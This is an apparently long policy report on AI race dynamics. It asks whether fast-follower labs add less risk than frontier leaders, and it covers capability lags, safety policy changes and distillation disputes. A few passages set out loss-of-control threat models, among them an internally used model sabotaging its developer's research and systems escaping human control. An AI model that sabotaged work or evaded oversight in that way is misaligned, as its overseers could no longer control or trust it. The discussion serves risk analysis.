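# Are fast followers safer than frontier leaders? Position in the AI race and overall risk

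## What leading, following and being safer mean

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models in the world, and others match those models some months later through their own research, copying, or both. Anyone who runs, funds or regulates such a company has reason to ask whether the followers add less to the total danger from AI than the leaders do.

A company can reduce the risk from its own models by following, since a weaker model can do less damage and the company can learn from the mistakes of those ahead. But following also leaves the lead to somebody else. Whether the world gains from that depends on who takes over, how fast they move and what kind of damage one has in mind. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and has a good deal to gain from the view that careful companies should lead. Even so, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,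 Part 2*, acknowledges that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Leaders, followers and the frontier

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A leader is a developer whose best model is at the frontier, a follower is one whose best model is behind it, and a fast follower is behind by months rather than years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms. Each firm chooses, at every moment, a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (flat out). Its capability A is the running total of those speeds, and the frontier is max(A₁, A₂). If the firms tie, neither is a follower.

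Real capability varies too much between tasks to measure on one scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it "jagged" because early in 2026 the leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A company can therefore lead in software and trail in biology, and its position in biology is what matters for the risk of biological weapons.

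A company can also lead with its unreleased models while trailing with its released ones. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back on its next frontier model, and news outlets described the step in three ways. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a later release date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026), the company had put off training its next flagship until January.

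A company that finishes a model but doesn't release it is still at the frontier, and its staff can use the model to build the next one, whereas a company that delays training gives up part of its lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm can hide its internal capability for a while, it can build a larger lead before rivals respond, and mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and gives some figures, including how the company divides its compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) lists three uses for it: serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research. Compute that goes to one use is not available for the others,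 so a lab can move compute from capability research to safety and slow down without shrinking.

### Three dangers

"Safer" needs an object, and the three dangers that matter most here respond to a developer's position in different ways.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as an AI system durably operating beyond effective human control, with irreversible consequences. A leader that keeps its best model in-house still carries this risk, because a model used only for the company's own research could sabotage that research.

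Misuse means using a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are a particular concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes their risks as spreading irreversibly across borders after release, and their safeguards as fairly easy for users to remove. A follower that publishes its weights may therefore pose a greater misuse risk than a leader that only sells access to its model.

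Concentration of power means that AI gives a government or company power that nobody else can check. Semafor's summary of an earlier essay by Amodei gives the example of autocratic states that use AI for repression. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies this worry to companies and objects to entrusting Amodei with so much power while Anthropic is winning the race. A follower close behind the leader reduces this danger by denying the leader a monopoly, but it also raises the risk of misuse because more actors have a dangerous capability.

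### Own-model risk and overall risk

Own-model risk is the danger from the models that one developer builds, uses and releases. Overall risk is the danger from all developers together, including how each one changes what the others do. People who argue about whether a company should lead often mean different kinds of risk.

Anthropic's safety policy has shifted its focus from the risk posed by the company's own models to overall risk. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, a policy on which dangers a developer tests for and which safeguards it then requires. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by saying that the old policy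 aimed to bring the risk from the company's own models down to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did, whereas for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also warn about decisions based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a company may proceed whenever its marginal risk is small, it has an incentive to argue that the risk is small. This incentive is probably strongest for followers, since a model slightly weaker than one already on sale seems to add no risk. A dozen followers could each reason this way and together add a lot of risk.

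Theorists' conclusions about how much risk a follower adds rest on their assumptions, which differ. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the chance of disaster depends only on how far the frontier has moved ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, so a follower's own AI models add no risk while it stays behind. Gan assumes that the follower's AI models carry their own hazard and that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. In Gan's model, the follower can be the main source of catastrophe. The limited evidence available suggests that danger can't be judged from a capability ranking alone. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* found that capability alone could not explain the differences in risk across 13 frontier models, though the results come from contained simulations and cover one of the three dangers.

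### Four channels from position to overall risk

A developer's place in the race affects overall risk through its own models, the pace it forces on rivals, the knowledge it gives them and the standards it sets.

The risk from a company's own models comes first because it is the part the company controls. Gan divides this risk into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping a model in service at its current level of capability, so it grows with time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model that nobody understands yet, so it grows with the size of the move. A follower takes each step after the leader and may learn from the leader's experience, provided the leader has shared it and the follower pays attention.

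Pace is harder to predict. In a second paper, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Each lab keeps the benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the hazard that speed adds, so all of them go faster than they would jointly choose. If one lab slows a little from a level race, the others may slow as well or may speed up. Write N for the number of labs, Π for the prize, and B for the value each lab keeps if it survives without winning. The others slow when

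Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when the prize is smaller than that. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so any prize at all is enough to make the rival ease off. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Part of the reason is that a rival whose odds have just improved already expects a larger payoff, which makes a further gain in speed worth less in proportion. The formula is only as good as its setup, in which labs care about money and survival and choose their speed once. Governments may behave worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

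Knowledge leaks from leaders to followers even when leaders try to prevent it, and sometimes leaders publish it themselves. According to Lawfare, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Leaders have since become more cautious. When the independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be right, but the redactions also keep the public from checking the company's safety claims.

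The case for a careful leader rests mostly on its influence over other companies' standards, which Amodei calls a race to the top. A company publishes its safety techniques for others to adopt, and its good practices attract recruits and customers, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice had swayed them, after which those companies "become much more interested" in it. This is one executive's anecdote, but other evidence fits it. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and they trace parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union to such documents. They also fear that other companies will treat Anthropic's 2026 revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Amodei allows in a footnote that a company can also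 drive a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully.

### A careful firm and a careless one

These channels can work in opposite directions. Suppose two AI firms, one careful and one careless, have independent chances p and q of causing a catastrophe over the coming year. Overall risk is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The careful firm leads at first, but then it slows down and the careless firm passes it.

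| Invented case | Careful firm's own-model risk | Careless firm's own-model risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm leads | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |
| Careful firm second, careless firm eases off | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Careful firm second, careless firm presses on | 2% | 14% | 15.7% |

Moving to second place halves the careful firm's own-model risk in both cases. The careless firm might ease off because it had been copying the leader's ideas and now has nobody to copy, or because it no longer fears losing. It might press on because customers and investors flock to it now that it leads, and it would then be training models of a kind nobody has tested, with the same thin checks as before. The careless firm's risk only has to rise from 8 percent to above 9.9 percent for the careful firm's move to increase overall risk.

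Simulations can produce the same reversal. Gan's has a leading country and a follower, and caps the leader's monthly risk, which slows its development whenever the danger gets too high. The cap lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when the leader is considered alone, but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is racing. The cap takes effect late, when models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. The scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe built in, so these percentages are not forecasts. They do show that a rule can reduce the risk from one developer's models, as intended, and still increase the overall risk.

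### Pointless or decisive

Two claims about a leader's restraint follow from all this, and they can't both be right in general.

According to the first, restraint is pointless because others will build whatever the leader declines to build. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one of its executives saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic goes further in its written policy, arguing that pausing alone could be harmful because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

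The opposite claim is that the leader's restraint is decisive, because nobody else can advance the frontier until they catch up, and the months that takes are very valuable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for a coordinated slowdown, saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making models behave as intended. Gan considers a leader that slows down alone. In the same scenario where the risk ceiling backfired, a leader that stops completely for 12 months but continues its safety research cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. That result depends heavily on the assumptions that the follower needs a full 12 months to catch up and that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both sides.

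Anthropic's own policy is consistent with both claims. An appendix to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", and the appendix does not define "significant" in months.

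## How far followers trail the frontier

A lead matters much less if rivals can close it in weeks than if they need most of a year, and published estimates of the gap vary almost that widely. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it had "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Just two months earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then, was about eight months behind. Kimi K3 is a better model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but most of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert scores into months.

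### From a test score to a number of months

The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the level the follower has now reached. To compute it, one first needs all the models on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI has built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the scores of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). It borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmarks as questions of unknown difficulty, and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the scores at once. Models can then share a scale even if they didn't all sit the same tests. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

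p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on this scale in data that Epoch AI published that May. The first leading model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed the frontier by 153 days, or about five months.

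The capability gap compares the same follower, Kimi K2.6, with the best model available on a given day. On 20 April that was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew by more than a quarter, to 7.8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because the date when a leader first reached Kimi K2.6's level had not changed.

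Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the frontier moves. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points equals a lag of six months at the faster pace and fourteen months at the slower one. If the frontier speeds up and the gap in points stays the same, the lag in months shrinks even though the follower is no closer to the leader in capability.

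Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the year before. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These claims don't contradict each other, because a few percent can represent many months of work near the top of a test, where the best models score close together.

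### Estimates for open-weight models

Most published estimates compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, whose developer keeps the parameters private. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11) for the year to date.

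For the later estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and measured how far back one had to go to find a frontier model that was not significantly better. It counted a tie if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns, made by resampling the benchmark scores. This rule favors followers, and the estimated lag rises from four months to six if the open model must have the higher score. The increase from three months to four does not show that followers were losing ground, because four months is well within the first estimate's interval and the two procedures differ.

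The choice of tests affects the measured lag more than the tie rule does. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. It set score thresholds on each test, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so.

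CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit that pattern. The model was about level with two-month-old models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, it scored 90 percent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 against GPT-5.5's 78. Over the whole suite, GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Its odds were therefore roughly twelve times as high as DeepSeek's.

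CAISI has an interest in finding a long Chinese lag, because its parent agency has a mission to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and the 17-benchmark comparison showed the same divide between public and private tests.

Two bloggers have calculated lags on a popular alternative, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) covers every leading open model up to June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) adds Kimi K3 and calculates a preliminary score for it on Epoch's index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that summer by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures hacking ability. The table compares these results with CAISI's, including those in its *Assessment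 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is another Chinese developer.

| Open-weight model, 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | General capability | Hacking, short tasks | Hacking, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2.2 months | 8 months, CAISI | 5 months, UK AISI | over 7 months, UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 3.4 months | 6 months, CAISI | 4 months, UK AISI | just under 7 months, UK AISI |
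| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months, scaling01 | – | – |

The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lag for each of the three models. scaling01 points out that agent work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index's weight, and would call it an index of everyday usefulness rather than intelligence.

Both followers' and leaders' models have improved since. In October 2026, Lee and Barry of Epoch AI estimated that the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models (*Open-weight models*). A month earlier, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

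### China and the United States

The lag between countries is different from the lag between open and closed models, though the two are often conflated in headlines. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That average is twice the open–closed lag over nearly the same years, partly because Meta, an American company, briefly matched the frontier in 2024 with its open-weight Llama 3.1-405B. Since then the best open models have nearly always been Chinese, so the two lags now mostly measure the same companies.

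CAISI has found Chinese models behind the best American ones in every evaluation. These included DeepSeek's models in 2025 and, that November, Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model at its release. CAISI put the lag at eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, in line with Epoch's long-run average.

Neither lag covers American followers with closed models, which can be much closer to the frontier. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Meta's Muse Spark scores 155.1, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI models first reached 62 days before Muse Spark's release. A fast follower in California may be two months behind, while one in Beijing may be five or six months behind. People who argue about whether a careful leader should slow down don't always say which of these followers they expect to take the lead.

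### The lag since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first open model to match it, DeepSeek-V2, came about 14 months later. By July 2024 the lag had almost disappeared. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B on a par with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best model and only a month old. In September OpenAI's first reasoning models widened the gap again.

DeepSeek narrowed the gap with R1, an open reasoning model released on 20 January 2025. The table applies the subtraction from the Kimi K2.6 example to R1 and to some later models that were the best open ones at release. The scores come from two slightly different editions of Epoch AI's index.

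| Best open model at release | Score | First leading model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek R1 update, May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |

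R1 looks like an exception, and the later figures vary without a clear trend. They also understate a follower's usual lag, because they measure it on the day a new model is released, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was also smallest around R1 and has grown since.

Other analysts think followers are catching up. yaroslavvb finds that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from almost ten months at DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between two and three and a half months in the spring of 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compare open and closed models across three eras, each with its own benchmarks. They measure how long open models took to match each era's first important closed model. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, it took 8.5 months.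 In the current era of agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They say that the time has halved with each era.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and a follower that matches the model that opened an era can still trail the frontier. Anthropic had already released two successors to Opus 4.5 by the time Kimi K2.6 passed it. Still, UK AISI found independent evidence that the gap is narrowing in hacking. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for those released in spring 2026. Followers have most likely gained on leaders in coding and agent work, where developers now concentrate their effort, but have gained little or nothing in general capability.

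Open models' gains on closed models in hacking may not last. UK AISI cautions that the open models it tested had matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Epoch's October estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag is consistent with the lag widening again, but this is weak evidence because the two organisations use different tests.

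### What distorts the figures

Followers tune their models for well-known public tests, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI calls this a plausible reason why open models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its own estimates of the gap may therefore be too low. Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. All the models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90 percent on its three mathematics tests, so those results are almost useless for judging who is ahead.

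Some errors instead make open models look weaker than they are. Researchers who want to keep their test questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model on hardware it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

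Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because outsiders can't correct for them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anyone who computed a lag in March was therefore comparing followers with an outdated frontier.

Release dates also differ from training dates. OpenAI waited 218 days after training ended to release GPT-4, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic offered to the general public. The lag between two companies' training runs is the lag between their releases, plus the leader's delay, minus the follower's, so a follower that spends less time than the leader on testing before release looks closer than it is. If the releases are five months apart, and the leader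 waited 114 days while the follower waited 30, the real lag is almost eight months.

A subtler distortion is that all these figures measure only gaps that followers have already closed. In July 2026, scaling01 instead extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai to project when they would match Mythos Preview's score. The projected lag was 6.6 to 12.5 months from the model's April launch, compared with a backward-looking lag of about five months. The projection assumes that the trends hold, and the Mythos Preview score is itself an estimate, but the longer figure is more relevant to a leader judging how far ahead it is.

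Finally, the models are uneven in ways that a single number doesn't show. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's tests of building web pages, which Axios cited as evidence that the American lead had gone. But it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 notes that none of them covered hacking, biology or chemistry. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. A model that does well on the right tests may still be less useful in practice. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the composite that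 Cloutier and colleagues built, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

In mid-2026, the best open or Chinese models probably trail the frontier by five to eight months in general capability, measured from release to release. Estimates of one or two months come from tests that followers chose themselves or that favour their strengths.

### Which lag matters for which danger

Concentration of power depends on the lag between companies or between countries, whether or not anyone publishes model weights. Even this lag understates a leader's advantage, because a company with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

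Loss of control can happen before a model is released, so the relevant lag is between the dates when leaders and followers first put comparable models to work internally. The skill to watch is AI research, and followers may be closer to the frontier in at least parts of it than their general scores suggest. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI experiments run fast on a chip.

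The risk of misuse depends on how far followers lag in the specific dangerous skill, measured to the day the weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. Published estimates of the lag in hacking, from July and October 2026, are between four and seven months, which UK AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare. How skilled a model is at hacking matters as much as how far it lags. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 had trouble with exploits but still took over a small, poorly defended simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

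No comparable figure exists for biological weapons. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded how readily and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct.

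## How knowledge passes from leaders to followers

Followers spend far less than leaders and still stay within about five to eight months of the frontier, because they don't have to discover everything themselves. They get the rest from published papers, released models, new hires, the outputs of rivals' models, theft, or the news that something works. A leader who wants to slow this spread has much more control over some of these routes than others.

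### Papers, weights and people

When a developer publishes a method, every rival can read it that day. To measure the value of public knowledge alone, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipe and public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer relying only on public recipes and text would have needed roughly 44 times less compute in 2025 than in 2019 for the same score. But their training runs were about ten million times smaller than a frontier run, and they think careful selection of text may matter less for big models.

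A released model passes on more than a paper does, because whoever downloads it also gets the result of the computing that went into it. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, some people explain China's steady catching up by saying that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, and other Chinese labs close most of the remaining gap through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get roughly level with the best open models, and that some had started only after DeepSeek. A follower that publishes its weights can therefore speed up many other labs, even if it never leads the race itself.

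American companies use this route too. The coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that other prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models.

Employees who switch companies take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that once labs had stopped publishing their methods, efficiency gains "primarily spread through employees switching companies". Cloutier and colleagues recall that many researchers left Meta for the French start-up Mistral, which by December 2023 had released one of the open models that were closing in on GPT-4. How fast knowledge spreads this way is hard to say because it depends on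 when the right person leaves.

### Distillation and theft

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original technique, the student model also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original technique is impossible with models accessed over the internet, because the provider doesn't expose the necessary information. Followers get only text, including worked solutions and code.

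Followers can acquire knowledge from leaders quickly. In a paper from November 2024, two months after OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using o1's answers to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They said they selected about 5,000 answers, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

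Distilled answers may be less important than their volume suggests. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says they mostly help to get a model started, and that the large improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, thinks Chinese labs could buy similar data from experts in China but find distillation cheaper and easier. If so, cutting off distillation would slow followers and raise their costs without stopping them.

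Distillation is also a poor way to take the lead, since there is less left to copy as the student model gets closer to its teacher. Epoch AI similarly argues that training on a rival's outputs and replicating its innovations mainly help labs with little compute catch up, and that these labs have a chance of overtaking only if they develop better algorithms and data of their own.

Theft can transfer a complete model, including one the leader has never released. Whoever copies the weights gets the leader's capabilities at once without paying for training, but doesn't learn from them how to build the next model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

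### The distillation dispute of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using another 25,000. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named those four companies, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. They also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained this way.

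The agencies described traffic that went through resellers and grey-market services known as transfer stations, and that switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that they alleged Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 less than seven weeks after Fable 5 came out, so if the allegation is right, it used the data very quickly. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that it was likely aware of the campaigns.

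China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) rejected the accusations as baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports showed them distilling Chinese models. CSET notes in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, an earlier statement about Kimi K3, that the ministry had also flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

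Hardly anyone disputes that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and uses it on its own models, but objects to false accounts and broken terms of service. American companies disagree about what the government should do. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have one in restricting their rivals.

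Sources disagree about how much of the catching up distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren's account, in which the large gains come from reinforcement learning, supports the second view. But the agencies also accused MiniMax of extracting reinforcement learning data, which would mean distillation is used at that stage too.

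Distillation may also make followers look closer to leaders than they are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios's warning that distillation produces models that "appear to match" American ones. That would fit the longer lags on private tests, although developers can get the same result by tuning for public tests. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but there is little public evidence that it is the main cause.

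### The demonstration that something works

A company that launches a product shows its rivals that the approach behind it works, even if it publishes nothing. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI launched o1-preview. On the composite score that Cloutier and colleagues use, R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points, whereas the best open model had trailed by 35.8 points at the start of the previous era.

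Data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help explain why copying o1 was so quick. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI therefore gained about 15 points almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. By December 2024 DeepSeek had V3, a model about level with GPT-4o, so it already had a suitable base for the new method.

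R1 isn't a clean test of how much a demonstration helps followers, because there had been earlier hints about the method. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer, and that one of OpenAI's papers and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown had pointed towards reasoning. The launch of o1 then gave rivals confidence that the method justified a large investment. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek also distilled data for R1.

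### What does not spread easily

Chips are the hardest thing to copy. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

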